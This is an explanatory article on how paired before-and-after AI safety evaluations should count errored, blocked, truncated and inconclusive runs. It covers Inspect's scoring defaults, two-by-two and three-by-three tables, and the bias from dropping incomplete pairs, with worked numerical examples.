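# Reporting inconclusive and failed runs in paired before-and-after evaluations of model safety

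## What a paired safety evaluation measures and what a missing result is

A paired safety evaluation gives an AI model the same test prompts or tasks before and after a change, and measures how much less often the model behaves unsafely after the change. The change may be new safety training, a filter that screens requests or answers, or an edit to the model's weights. The headline result is usually a single number, such as a fall of 20 percentage points in the share of unsafe answers. Some attempts produce no result because a server fails, an answer breaks off halfway, or the grader cannot tell whether the answer was unsafe. The prompt then has no before-and-after comparison, and the evaluators have to decide how to treat it when they compute the headline number.

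Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, made the policy case for testing models both with and without safeguards. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, they argued that either set of results is misleading on its own. Tests without safeguards show what an attacker could get by bypassing them through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse), further training or theft of the weights. Tests with safeguards show whether they work, but a model that refuses every dangerous request may still be dangerous once someone removes the refusals. If a model is harmless only because it knows too little, its results offer no assurance that safeguards will work on a more capable successor.

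Bowen and colleagues reviewed company disclosures and found that OpenAI had published both kinds of result for its o1 model, Anthropic had reported only on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google had reported only on the safeguarded Gemini 1.5. These models date from 2024, so the survey describes practice at that time. The paper argues that evaluations should also guide strategy, including plans for when safeguards fail. This is its reply to the objection that a developer needs to show only that a model lacks the dangerous ability or that it reliably refuses. The paper recommends which versions to test, the minimum that companies should disclose and what access governments should have, but it does not address items that end without a result. If a company disclosed only whether a score crossed a threshold, which is the paper's suggested minimum, outsiders could not see such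 items.

The proposal also covers more than strictly paired evaluations. Its demonstration used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions to measure what four models knew, and 39 open-ended dangerous requests to measure how often they complied. Subtracting one score from the other would be meaningless, because a before-and-after difference requires the same items and the same kind of grading on both sides. The "before" model need not come first. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse in one process, so no unsafeguarded version exists, and Bowen and colleagues note that the developer must then build one specially.

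Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, come closer to the strict design. They took publicly shared models that others had trained further for special purposes, often weakening their safety. They scored each model with and without a small patch to its weights, on prompts they had not used to build the patch. With the patch, the average safety score on their panel of small Llama models rose by about 8.5 points.

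### Why both versions get the same items

Prompts differ a great deal in how easily they draw out unsafe behaviour. If the "after" version got milder prompts, it would look safer even if it were not. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams. If one student scores 60% on last year's exam and another scores 50% on this year's, the first may only have had an easier exam. The same gap is better evidence of a difference in ability when both students take the same exam.

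The statistics behind this are short. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the score on an item as an expected score for that item plus a random part. When two models answer the same n items, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

(variance of scores before + variance of scores after − 2 × covariance) / n

The covariance is positive whenever the two models tend to do well or badly on the same items, which Miller expects even of unrelated models. Two versions of one model should agree even more closely. The gain from pairing can be large. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, Wang calculates that a model scoring around 50% must beat another by 11 points to reach conventional statistical significance in an unpaired comparison. A paired comparison reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers to each question as well reduces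 it to 2 to 4 points.

Averaging helps because pairing does not remove one source of noise: the same model can answer the same prompt differently on another day. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *SafeStart*, which tested whether speeding up certain models by running fewer of their internal subnetworks weakened refusals. They gave each prompt to the original and the accelerated model, and both always chose the most probable next word. This should make answers repeatable, but on real hardware they can still vary. The team therefore also reran the original model four times with the prompts in shuffled order. Across 84 comparisons of a model with itself, the share of harmful answers moved by up to 2.75 percentage points, so an apparent two-point improvement in that set-up would not be evidence of a real change.

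### Items, runs, graders and verdicts

An *item* is one test prompt or task, given to the model both before and after the change. A *run* is one attempt by the model at one item, including the grading. The *grader* is the program, model or person that labels the run safe or unsafe, and that label is the *verdict*. The before run and the after run on the same item form a *pair*.

Potraghloo and colleagues used 472 harmful requests from two public collections as items, and their main grader was Llama Guard 3, a model trained to label text as safe or harmful. For one of the models tested, under a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, the share of answers judged harmful rose from 46.6% to 65.0%, or 18.4 points. With human labels included, the rise was 13.6 points. A verdict therefore depends on the grader, and changing the grader can move the result by several points even when no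 verdict is missing.

A run can fail to yield a verdict in two broad ways. In an *errored run*, software, hardware or a service failed. In an *inconclusive run*, the model finished but the grader could not label the outcome safe or unsafe. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) make a similar distinction for medical diagnostic tests in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. They separate a missing result, where nobody recorded anything, from an uninterpretable one, where the test took place but its outcome cannot be read. Their third category is intermediate results, which are readable but fall between positive and negative.

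Some graders have a label for such cases. In a test within *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, a grader model sorts each final reply into one of four classes: intervene, proceed, clarify and unclear. An "unclear" reply means that the run finished without a clear verdict. A "clarify" reply is harder to score, because asking the user a question might count as safe behaviour or as neither safe nor unsafe. Evaluators who want a two-way verdict have to decide which before they look at the results.

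A *complete pair* has a verdict on both sides. An *incomplete pair* lacks a verdict on at least one side.

### The score change and the two-by-two table

Let X be 1 if the before run on an item was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, and let Y be the same for the after run. For each pair, D = X − Y. An unsafe run that became safe gives D = 1, an *improved* pair. A safe run that became unsafe gives D = −1, a *worsened* pair. An unchanged pair gives 0. The *score change* is the mean of D over all n pairs:

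score change = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ) / n = (improved pairs − worsened pairs) / n

The score change, in percentage points, is the unsafe rate before minus the unsafe rate after, so a positive number means improvement. The rise in harmful answers that Potraghloo and colleagues found is a score change of −18.4 points.

Take an invented evaluation of a new safety filter with 200 prompts, in which 20 pairs lack a verdict on one side or both. The other 180 pairs are complete:

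| | After: unsafe | After: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: unsafe** | 27 | 45 | 72 |
| **Before: safe** | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| **Total** | 36 | 144 | 180 |

The unsafe rate fell from 72 in 180 (40%) to 36 in 180 (20%). Counting pairs gives the same drop, since 45 improved and 9 worsened, and (45 − 9) / 180 is 20 percentage points. This figure is the *complete-pair estimate*, the score change calculated only from complete pairs. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance in the choice of prompts and in the model's answers, is about 3.8 points. If the before and after runs had used different prompts but produced the same two rates, the standard error would be about 4.7 points, and reducing it to 3.8 would take about 277 prompts in each run.

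The cells of the table give more information than the net change. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, gave an AI agent the record of an earlier failed task, with or without the later repair, and checked whether the agent then completed a new task. In one setting, the success rate was 45% either way, but ten tasks had changed from failure to success and ten from success to failure. A safety filter with that pattern would have a score change of zero while letting through ten requests that the model used to handle safely, and anyone deciding whether to deploy it would want to know which requests those were.

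McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such a table, uses only the improved and worsened pairs, not the 126 unchanged pairs or the 20 incomplete ones. Its null hypothesis, as given in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, is that the two underlying rates are equal. If they are, a pair that changes should be as likely to improve as to worsen. In the exact version of the test, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 45 to 9 would then be less than one in a million.

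### Adding "no verdict" to the table

The two-by-two table gives no sign that the evaluation began with 200 prompts. A third row and a third column put the rest back:

| | After: unsafe | After: safe | After: no verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: unsafe** | 27 | 45 | 10 | 82 |
| **Before: safe** | 9 | 99 | 4 | 112 |
| **Before: no verdict** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 38 | 146 | 16 | 200 |

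This layout, too, comes from medicine. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a study in which stroke patients each received two ward rounds on the same day, one by video and one at the bedside. The outcome of each round was a correct or incorrect assessment, and some patients had only one outcome available. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* likewise recommends putting indeterminate scans in a third category rather than leaving those patients out, and using a full three-by-three table where the reference test can also be indeterminate.

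Hengelbrock and colleagues set the bottom-right cell, for patients with neither outcome, to zero and remove those patients from the analysis. That suits a method designed to use every observed outcome, since those patients have none. It is a poor fit for a safety evaluation because the evaluators fixed the list of 200 prompts in advance, and a prompt that produced no result in either run is still one of the 200. Removing the two prompts in that cell would hide the fact that the procedure does not work on part of the test set.

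The larger table in the invented example shows 16 missing verdicts on the after side, when the filter was on, and only 6 on the before side. Of the 14 pairs with a verdict only on the before side, 10 (71%) were unsafe on that side, compared with 40% of the complete pairs. The incomplete pairs therefore do not look like a random sample of all pairs. As Hengelbrock and colleagues point out, the complete-pair estimate is biased when the chance of a missing outcome depends on the outcome itself.

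Most incomplete pairs still have one verdict, though, which limits D to two values. If the before run was unsafe and the after verdict is missing, D can only be 1 or 0, so the pair either improved or stayed the same. If the before run was safe, D can only be 0 or −1. D can take any of its three values only in the two pairs with no verdict. The score change over all 200 pairs is (36 + the sum of 20 unknown values of D) / 200.

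### Two meanings of "inconclusive"

Statisticians also call a whole comparison "inconclusive" when the data are too imprecise to settle the question. Nguy (2026) uses the word this way in *More Context, Same Budget*, which compares two methods of retrieving evidence for 7,405 questions. Of these, 1,952 improved and 192 worsened, so the paired difference, computed by the same subtraction as above, is a gain of 23.8 points. Nguy decided before seeing the result that a gain would count as a win only if the lower end of its adjusted confidence interval exceeded 3 points. For one group of 1,487 questions, the gain was 4.2 points but the lower end was 1.8, so Nguy labeled that comparison INCONCLUSIVE.

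All of those 1,487 questions had an outcome (163 improved, 1,223 were unchanged and 101 worsened). In the safety-filter example, 20 pairs have no before-and-after result, but McNemar's test on the remaining pairs is still highly decisive. A comparison can be both imprecise and missing results, since every dropped pair leaves a smaller sample and a wider interval. More items or repeated answers will make an imprecise comparison more precise, but they won't resolve a prompt on which the grader cannot decide. For that, the evaluators need a second attempt, a better grader or a count of the results that remain unknown.

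## How runs without a verdict are classified and counted

The three-by-three table for the safety-filter example shows 22 runs without a verdict but not why they lack one. The reasons matter because some of these runs may warrant a verdict, and because evaluation software often drops such runs or records them as zeros before anyone draws up a table.

A run goes through several stages between prompt and score. The evaluation program sends the prompt to the model, usually over the internet to the company that hosts it (the provider). The provider may screen the request or the answer with a filter of its own. The model writes an answer or, in a test of an AI agent, works through a series of commands in a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from other systems. A grader reads the result, and scoring code extracts the verdict from the grader's text and turns it into a number. Each stage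 can fail in its own way:

| Source of failure | Examples | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Refusal, empty answer, wrong format, answer cut off at a length limit | Verdict on the model (disputed for cut-off answers) |
| The provider's filter | Declined request, answer stopped midway | Disputed |
| Infrastructure | Network fault, overloaded server, dead sandbox | Errored run (disputed for time limits) |
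| The grader | Unreadable grade, panel of graders without a majority | Inconclusive run |
| The scoring code | Bug, unusable reference answer | Errored run |

A refusal or a garbled answer counts as the model's behaviour, since a user would have received the same text. If evaluators left such answers out of a capability test, a model could raise its score by answering only the easy questions. A failure in the grader or the scoring code carries no information about the model, because the model's answer is still in the log and evaluators can fix the fault and score the saved answer. Infrastructure failures usually belong with grader and scoring failures, since the model never got to finish. An agent that wrecks its own sandbox is an exception, because the crash may be part of the behaviour under test.

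These conventions come largely from capability tests and need some adapting for safety evaluations. A refusal of a harmful request counts as safe. The wrong format matters little if the grader reads free text, since instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous without the requested heading. An empty answer harms nobody, but it is harder to classify because it could come from a model that declined, a filter that blocked the reply or a fault in the connection.

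### Three outcomes in Inspect

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has unusually explicit rules for these cases. They apply to the "scorer", the code that grades a run, with or without a grader model. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a scorer can return a verdict, which enters the average. It can raise an error, in which case the run is classified as errored and has an error message but no score. Or it can return an unscored result, which is Inspect's version of an inconclusive run. Inspect gives this result the value "not a number" (NaN), keeps it in the log, and leaves it out of the average.

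UK AISI illustrates the rules with four samples:

| Sample | What the scorer did | Value | In the average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marked the answer correct | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Marked the answer incorrect | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Raised an error | None | No |
| 4 | Could not read the grader's verdict | NaN | No |

Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, calculated from two of the four samples. Its summary counts list two samples as scored and one as unscored. The summary counts omit the fourth sample, which errored and appears only in its own record.

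Now suppose that sample 3 failed earlier, while the model was still working. If evaluators turn on the score_on_error option, the scorer grades whatever the model had produced by then. If it marks that partial work incorrect, accuracy is 1/3 (33%) instead of the 50% reported with the option off, even though the model did the same thing in both cases. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, the option suits evaluations in which a crash is a meaningful result, such as when an agent breaks down after doing part of a task. The scorer must handle an incomplete record, which may contain no answer from the model. If the scorer also fails, the run stays errored and has no score.

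Inspect handles unreadable output differently depending on which model wrote it. If the model under test leaves out the answer pattern that the task requires, Inspect's pattern-matching scorers mark the response incorrect, with the reason code `invalid_response_format`. If a grader model leaves out its grade, Inspect leaves the result unscored, with the code `grader_failed`. The other standard codes are `refusal` and `no_response`, for the model under test, and `scoring_failed`, for other failures of the scorer. These codes let evaluators sort missing verdicts by cause, but they are optional, and UK AISI warns that a missing code does not prove that scoring succeeded.

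Some grader failures are also recorded without the `grader_failed` code. If the request to the grader model fails and the failure reaches the scorer, Inspect records a scoring error; only an unreadable reply counts as unscored. Counting all grader failures therefore requires checking both the errored and the inconclusive runs.

A scorer can also return nothing (`None` in the code). UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* reserves this for items outside a scorer's scope, such as an essay question that reaches a scorer for computer code. Returning `None` creates no score entry and does not add to the unscored count. If a scorer returned `None` when its grader failed, Inspect's summary would omit the failure, and the only sign of it would be a total smaller than the number of items.

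### Error thresholds

By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first errored run. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* defends this default because failing fast is better than "silently running broken code". It also recommends that programmers distinguish "no data" from an empty collection, which is similar to distinguishing a missing verdict from an empty answer.

Stopping at every error is impractical when an evaluation takes hours and depends on an unreliable service. Evaluators can relax the rule with Inspect's `fail_on_error` setting. A value of 0.1 allows errors in up to 10% of samples, 5 allows five errors, and False allows any number. Unless `score_on_error` is on, Inspect doesn't score the errored runs it tolerates, and it warns evaluators that some samples failed.

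With 200 prompts, a threshold of 0.1 allows 20 errors. In the safety-filter example, the before side lacks 6 verdicts and the after side lacks 16, so both evaluations would finish even if every missing verdict came from an error. The threshold applies to each evaluation separately, so two evaluations with 20 errors each, on different prompts, would both finish and leave 40 of the 200 pairs incomplete.

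Inspect does not treat unscored results as errors, so they don't count towards the error threshold. A grader could return unreadable grades for half the prompts without stopping the evaluation.

An evaluation can also end with the status "success" when some items have no verdict. This always happens in Inspect if evaluators turn on `score_on_error` and turn off the threshold, and it can happen after the whole evaluation program crashes. Inspect normally marks the unfinished samples as cancelled after a crash so that a later attempt can run them again. Some samples hang on every attempt, however, which would keep the evaluation from ever finishing. UK AISI therefore offers a setting that permanently records unfinished samples as errors and, if every other sample is accounted for, closes the log as a success. A separate limit can prevent this when too many samples were unfinished, for instance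 because the provider was down, but evaluators have to set it themselves.

### Repeated attempts

When evaluators run each item several times in Inspect, each round of attempts is called an epoch. By default, Inspect averages an item's scores across epochs before it calculates anything else, which can hide missing verdicts. In UK AISI's example, an item with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt averages to 1.0, and the summary shows one scored item and no unscored ones.

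In a safety test, the loss could be much larger. If four of a prompt's five attempts ended without a readable grade and the fifth was safe, the prompt would count as fully safe with nothing missing. Averaging also turns the label for "no answer" into an ordinary zero, and it can discard reason codes if they differ between attempts. The log still keeps the individual results, so evaluators can recover the true count from it.

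Some ways of combining attempts create missing verdicts. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes a majority rule that returns a score only if more than half of the attempts agree on it. Under this rule, an item with one safe and one unsafe attempt gets no score, even though both attempts had a clear verdict. The model's inconsistency is useful information in a safety evaluation and a poor reason to drop the item. Averaging the two attempts would give the item an unsafe rate of 50%.

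### Changes between versions

The same failure can also count differently from one month to the next. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records these changes to Inspect between July and October 2026:

| Date | Event | Earlier treatment | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Unreadable grade from a grader model | Incorrect | Unscored |
| 17 July | Errored run scored under `score_on_error` | Left out of the metrics | Included in the metrics |
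| 30 August | OpenAI policy block during or at the end of a reply | Failed sample | Content-filter stop |
| 2 September | Panel of graders without a majority | Most common grade, with ties broken by grader order | Unscored |
| 16 September | Multiple-choice item without any options | Incorrect | Error |
| 25 September | Run cancelled by something outside Inspect | Scored as if complete | Error |
| 1 October | OpenAI response under its biological-risk policy | Failed sample | Content-filter stop |

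Most of these changes stop Inspect from giving a verdict where it had no basis for one. Some of the old behaviour was plainly wrong. Before September, Inspect marked an answer correct if the grader wrote "CI", a malformed grade that mixes the letters for correct and incorrect. OpenAI's blocks are an exception, because they used to produce errored runs and are now scored like any other answer.

A team that did its before runs in June and its after runs in September could therefore measure an update to Inspect along with the change to its model. Using one version of Inspect for both avoids this. If the runs already exist, the team can rescore both sets of saved answers with the same version, but a run that failed in June because of an OpenAI block may have no answer to score. UK AISI also cautions that rescoring old logs can change both the results and the number of samples they are based on.

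### Provider blocks, time limits and truncation

Anthropic's Claude 5 models have safety classifiers, programs that can decline a request. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect receives the refusal as a normal response with the stop reason `content_filter`. The run is then scored, typically as zero, which looks the same as a genuine failure at the task. If the refusal comes before the model has written anything, Anthropic returns empty content, so a scorer that reads only the text cannot distinguish a blocked response from an empty answer by the model.

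Whether a blocked run should get a verdict depends on what the evaluators are testing. If they want to know how safe a product is for its users, the provider's filter is part of the product and the block is a safe outcome. If they want to know whether new safety training worked, the filter hides the behaviour they want to observe, so the run has no verdict. Bowen and colleagues drew this distinction between results with and without safeguards. In the safety-filter example, the evaluation set out to measure blocks by the new filter, not blocks by any other filter at the provider.

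Evaluators who want to separate blocks from answers can set Inspect to treat each block as an error. This setting also applies to grader models unless the evaluators exempt them. By default, the first error stops the evaluation, so evaluators who use the setting also have to allow errors.

Inspect can also be set to send a declined request to another Claude model. For Claude Fable 5, the only permitted substitute is Claude Opus 4.8. A grader can label the substitute's answer, but the label then applies to the wrong model. Inspect logs every substitution, and evaluators comparing two versions of one model should probably treat any pair with a substituted answer as incomplete.

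A run that reaches a limit in Inspect stops early without an error, and the scorer grades whatever exists, "nearly always" as incorrect according to UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* also assumes that an agent that runs out of messages will be scored as incorrect. This can be fair, because a budget can be part of the task, and an agent that needs ten times the budget has not done the task under the stated conditions. But a plain time limit also counts time spent waiting for an overloaded provider, which has nothing to do with the model. Inspect also offers a working limit, which excludes waits for rate limits (caps on how many requests a provider accepts) and for shared resources.

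How timed-out runs are counted affects a paired comparison when the change being tested makes the system slower. Suppose a new filter adds several seconds to every reply, and the test measures whether an agent completes a harmful task within 15 minutes. More of the runs with the filter will reach the limit and be counted as "did not complete the harmful task", so the filter will appear to work better than it does. UK AISI recommends having a capable model attempt the task first to see how many turns, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and seconds it takes. For a paired test, it would make sense to do this both with and without the filter.

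Grading can also time out. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, a reference page for Inspect's scorers, describes a time limit for parsing an answer, and an answer that exceeds it counts as incorrect. The limit is measured in real time on the evaluators' computer, so other work on the same machine can cause a timeout. The model may be at fault if its answer was extremely long or tangled. But if the computer was busy, a measurement failure is recorded as the model's error, which is hard to reconcile with the general rule in *Scoring Policy*.

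Truncated answers are hard to classify because they support an unsafe verdict much better than a safe one. If the model gave dangerous instructions before the cutoff, the answer is unsafe regardless of what would have followed. If the visible part is harmless, the rest might still have been dangerous, since a long answer may open with general remarks and reach the dangerous details only near the end. The same applies to agents that hit a time limit and to crashed runs that a scorer grades under `score_on_error`. A defensible rule for safety tests would be to accept an unsafe verdict on a fragment and treat a harmless fragment as inconclusive. Evaluators who use this rule still have to check whether the change being evaluated makes answers longer, because more of the after runs would then be truncated and lose their safe verdicts.

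### Defaults in other evaluation software

The AI software company DataRobot has a refusal benchmark, *safety_refusal*, in which a grader model labels each answer SAFE or UNSAFE. The harmful prompts can trigger a content filter on the request to the grader. The benchmark treats this as a grader failure and marks the run inconclusive instead of scoring it 0. Inspect would classify the same fault as a scoring error if it reached the scorer as a failed request. Both programs keep the fault out of the results, but they label it differently, so their tables of "errored" and "inconclusive" runs would not match.

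LangChain, which makes tools for building and testing AI applications, describes an optional setting that keeps errored runs out of the log. Its guide also shows how to find the examples that failed and add new attempts to the same experiment. If evaluators don't rerun the failed examples, the experiment contains fewer runs than the dataset has examples, and a reader who sees only the average has no reason to suspect that any are missing.

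### The direction of a default value

A zero counts against a model in some tests and in its favour in others. Inspect converts correct answers to 1, partly correct ones to 0.5, and both incorrect and missing answers to 0. On a mathematics test, an empty answer therefore lowers the score. In a safety test that records 1 when the model carries out a harmful request, the same zero means "not harmful". DataRobot's benchmark uses the opposite coding, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Scoring the grader's failures as 0 there would have recorded unsafe behaviour that nobody had observed.

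The safety-filter example shows how much this can matter:

| Treatment of runs without a verdict | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Score change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as not harmful | 82/200 (41.0%) | 38/200 (19.0%) | 22.0 points |
| Count as harmful | 88/200 (44.0%) | 54/200 (27.0%) | 17.0 points |
| Leave out of each side separately | 82/194 (42.3%) | 38/184 (20.7%) | 21.6 points |
| Leave out incomplete pairs | 72/180 (40.0%) | 36/180 (20.0%) | 20.0 points |

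The first two treatments differ by 5 points, and the gap has a simple source. Each missing verdict on the before side adds 1/200 to the score change if it counts as harmful, and each one on the after side subtracts 1/200. The difference between the two defaults is therefore

(missing after − missing before) / number of items = (16 − 6) / 200 = 5 percentage points

If both sides had been missing the same number of verdicts, the two defaults would have given the same score change, though that change might still be wrong. The third treatment is equivalent to running Inspect twice and subtracting one reported rate from the other, provided that every run without a verdict errored or was left unscored. Its result differs from the complete-pair estimate because it uses 194 prompts on one side and 184 on the other, so the comparison is not strictly paired.

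Sometimes a default applies that nobody chose. Inspect's standard conversion recognises certain labels, including "yes", "no", "true" and "false", and turns any other word into 0. UK AISI gives "pass" as an example of a word that becomes 0. A scorer that returned "safe" and "unsafe" would presumably get 0 for both unless its programmer supplied a conversion. If the evaluators read the average as an unsafe rate, they would see a rate of zero both before and after, and so no change. For scorers that return several values per run, UK AISI documents a more cautious default. Evaluators can choose to skip a missing value or count it as zero, but if they choose neither, the program stops with an error.

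The most misleading case is a change that breaks the model. Suppose a fault in the new filter makes the system return an empty answer to all 200 prompts. On a capability test, the score would fall to zero and somebody would investigate. On a safety test that counts empty answers as not harmful, the unsafe rate would fall from 41% to 0%, a drop of 41 points, compared with 22 for the working filter. Since 25 September 2026, several of Inspect's text-matching scorers have attached the code `no_response` to empty answers, but they leave the score unchanged. Counting these codes or sending a few harmless questions through the filter would reveal the fault, which the unsafe rate alone would not show.

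## How dropping incomplete pairs changes the measured improvement

Dropping the 20 incomplete pairs avoids guessing the missing verdicts, but it can bias the measured improvement. The complete-pair estimate for the safety filter is 20 points. That estimate is too high if the 20 dropped prompts would have improved less on average than the other 180, and too low if they would have improved more.

### The error formula

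Let m be the share of pairs that are incomplete, which is 20/200 or 10% for the safety filter. Every pair has a value of D (1 for improved, 0 for unchanged, −1 for worsened), including the incomplete pairs, although nobody observed theirs. The true score change, meaning the one the evaluators would have found if every run had produced a verdict, is a weighted average of the two groups:

true score change = (1 − m) × mean D in complete pairs + m × mean D in incomplete pairs

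The complete-pair estimate is just the mean D in complete pairs. Subtracting the true score change from it gives the error:

error = m × (mean D in complete pairs − mean D in incomplete pairs)

A positive error means that the estimate overstates the improvement, which happens only when the dropped pairs improved less, on average, than the pairs that were kept. If the dropped pairs improved more, the estimate understates the improvement.

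Survey statisticians use the same formula for people who don't respond. The US National Academies give the bias of an average among respondents as roughly the nonresponse rate times the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. Bose, of the US National Center for Education Statistics, gives the same product. The survey version concerns the average over all the samples a survey could have drawn. For a fixed list of 200 prompts, the formula is arithmetic and holds exactly.

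For the safety filter, the error is 10% of the difference between the measured improvement of 20 points and the unknown mean improvement of the 20 incomplete pairs. The error is zero if improved pairs outnumber worsened pairs by exactly four among those 20 pairs. The measured improvement is too high if the surplus is smaller than four and too low if it is larger.

The error can also be seen as measuring a different quantity. *Emulated target trials* use existing health records to imitate a randomised trial, and some records don't show whether a patient would have qualified for it. *Adjusting for Selection Bias Due to Missing Eligibility Criteria* (2024) points out that dropping these patients implicitly changes what researchers estimate, from the effect among all eligible patients to the effect among those with complete records. Likewise, the 20-point improvement is correct for the prompts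 on which both runs got a verdict, but someone deciding whether to deploy the filter needs to know the improvement across all 200.

### Case A: the missing prompts were safe before

Consider two variants of the evaluation, each with 200 prompts, 80 unsafe runs before the change and 20 missing verdicts, all on the after side. In case A, the missing verdicts fall on prompts that the model handled safely before:

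| Case A | After: unsafe | After: safe | After: no verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: unsafe** | 30 | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| **Before: safe** | 6 | 94 | 20 | 120 |
| **Total** | 36 | 144 | 20 | 200 |

Among the 180 complete pairs, 50 improved and 6 worsened, so the complete-pair estimate is 44/180, or 24.4 percentage points. This is higher than the true change would be in either extreme case. If all 20 missing runs were safe, the true change is 44/200, or 22 points. If all 20 were unsafe, it is (50 − 26)/200, or 12 points.

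The model had already handled the dropped prompts safely in the before run, so D could only be 0 or −1 for each of them. Removing such pairs from a group with a positive average always raises the average, so no set of missing verdicts could produce an improvement of 24.4 points across all the prompts. Even in the best case, where the model handled all 20 dropped prompts safely both times, dropping them removes 20 zeros from the average and adds 2.4 points to the measured improvement.

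Evaluators can therefore tell which way the estimate is wrong without knowing any of the missing verdicts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe such an exclusion in *JudgeSense*, a benchmark that tests whether a grader model gives the same verdict when someone rewords its instructions. One instruction in an earlier version reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", and they note that excluding the pairs with this instruction could only raise measured consistency, since those pairs were among the hardest.

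### Case B: the missing prompts were unsafe before

In case B, the 20 missing verdicts are for prompts that got an unsafe answer before the change. This could happen if a new filter cuts off unsafe answers partway and leaves fragments that the grader cannot label.

| Case B | After: unsafe | After: safe | After: no verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: unsafe** | 20 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
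| **Before: safe** | 6 | 114 | 0 | 120 |
| **Total** | 26 | 154 | 20 | 200 |

The complete-pair estimate is (40 − 6)/180, or 18.9 points. The dropped pairs could only have improved or stayed the same. The true change is 17 points if all 20 missing runs were unsafe and 27 points if all were safe, so the estimate could be up to 1.9 points too high or 8.1 points too low.

The measured improvement is too low if at least four of the 20 dropped prompts became safe. Of the 60 other prompts that were unsafe before, 40 became safe, so fewer than four would become safe only if the missing runs went much worse than the rest. Dropping these pairs therefore probably understates what the filter achieved, whereas dropping the pairs in case A certainly overstates it, although both cases lose 10% of their pairs.

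### Dropping runs on each side separately

Evaluators often calculate the before and after unsafe rates separately, using every available verdict, and subtract one from the other. In case B, the unsafe rate falls from 80/200 (40.0%) to 26/180 (14.4%), an improvement of 25.6 percentage points. Using only complete pairs gives 18.9 points. The after rate is the same in both calculations, but all 20 incomplete pairs had unsafe before runs, so dropping them lowers the before rate to 60/180 (33.3%).

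In case A the two methods change places. Dropping 20 safe prompts raises the before rate from 40.0% to 44.4%, so the complete-pair estimate is the higher one:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pairs only | 24.4 points | 18.9 points |
| Each side separately | 20.0 points | 25.6 points |
| True change if the 20 missing runs were unsafe | 12.0 points | 17.0 points |
| True change if the 20 missing runs were safe | 22.0 points | 27.0 points |

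One-sided dropping has its own error formula, which is the survey formula applied once to each side:

error = (share missing before × gap before) − (share missing after × gap after)

The gap on each side is the unsafe rate among runs with a verdict minus the unsafe rate among runs without one. Complete-pair estimates are wrong when the lost prompts would have improved by a different amount from the rest. One-sided estimates are wrong when the lost runs would have had a different unsafe rate from the rest, unless the errors on the two sides cancel. In case B, an improvement of 25.6 points is correct only if about 3 of the 20 missing runs were unsafe. That is optimistic, because all 20 prompts were unsafe before and a third of the comparable prompts stayed unsafe. At that rate, about 7 of the 20 would be unsafe.

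One-sided dropping keeps before verdicts that dropping whole pairs would discard. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), a study in which language models stand in for survey respondents, uses a similar approach. Between 12.8% and 13.7% of answers were missing on each of eight policy questions, and the gaps were concentrated among certain respondents. Deleting everyone with a gap would have removed a non-random group, so the researchers used whatever answers each question had. The ranking of the model's performance across groups and questions was similar whether or not they counted non-response, with a rank correlation of 0.90. However, a stable ranking is not enough for a safety evaluation, because its main result is the size of a difference.

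### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

The error depends on values that nobody observed, so evaluators have to consider why the verdicts are missing. The standard classification of missing data goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin. Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains that in Rubin's theory every data point has some probability of being missing. The three categories differ in what that probability depends on.

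Data are *missing completely at random* when every case is equally likely to be missing. In a safety evaluation, this could happen when a ten-minute network fault interrupts whichever prompts are running, provided that the evaluators shuffled the prompts. The complete pairs are then a random sample of all pairs, so dropping the incomplete ones does not bias the estimated improvement. The smaller sample does make the estimate less precise, and the lost pairs may still differ from the rest by chance.

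*Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how a model's surroundings influence its behaviour, reports that 6% of its samples failed. The errors came mostly from outside infrastructure and in short bursts, so the researchers expected them to have occurred before the model wrote anything. Bursts of errors are harmless only if the order of the prompts is unrelated to their content. If evaluators run all the weapons prompts in a row, a ten-minute fault could remove most of the samples on that topic.

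Data are *missing at random* when the probability that a verdict is missing depends only on information that the evaluators have, although such data would not be called random in everyday language. Suppose that the filter in case B cuts off answers only on prompts that were unsafe before, and is equally likely to cut off an answer to one of those prompts whether the full answer would have been safe or unsafe. The 60 such prompts with an after verdict can then be used to estimate the results for the 20 without one. Two-thirds of the 60 became safe, so about 13 of the missing 20 would have too, and the true change would be about 23.7 points. The complete-pair estimate is therefore almost 5 points too low even though the verdicts are missing at random. The same reasoning gives about 21.4 points in case A, where the complete-pair estimate is 3 points too high.

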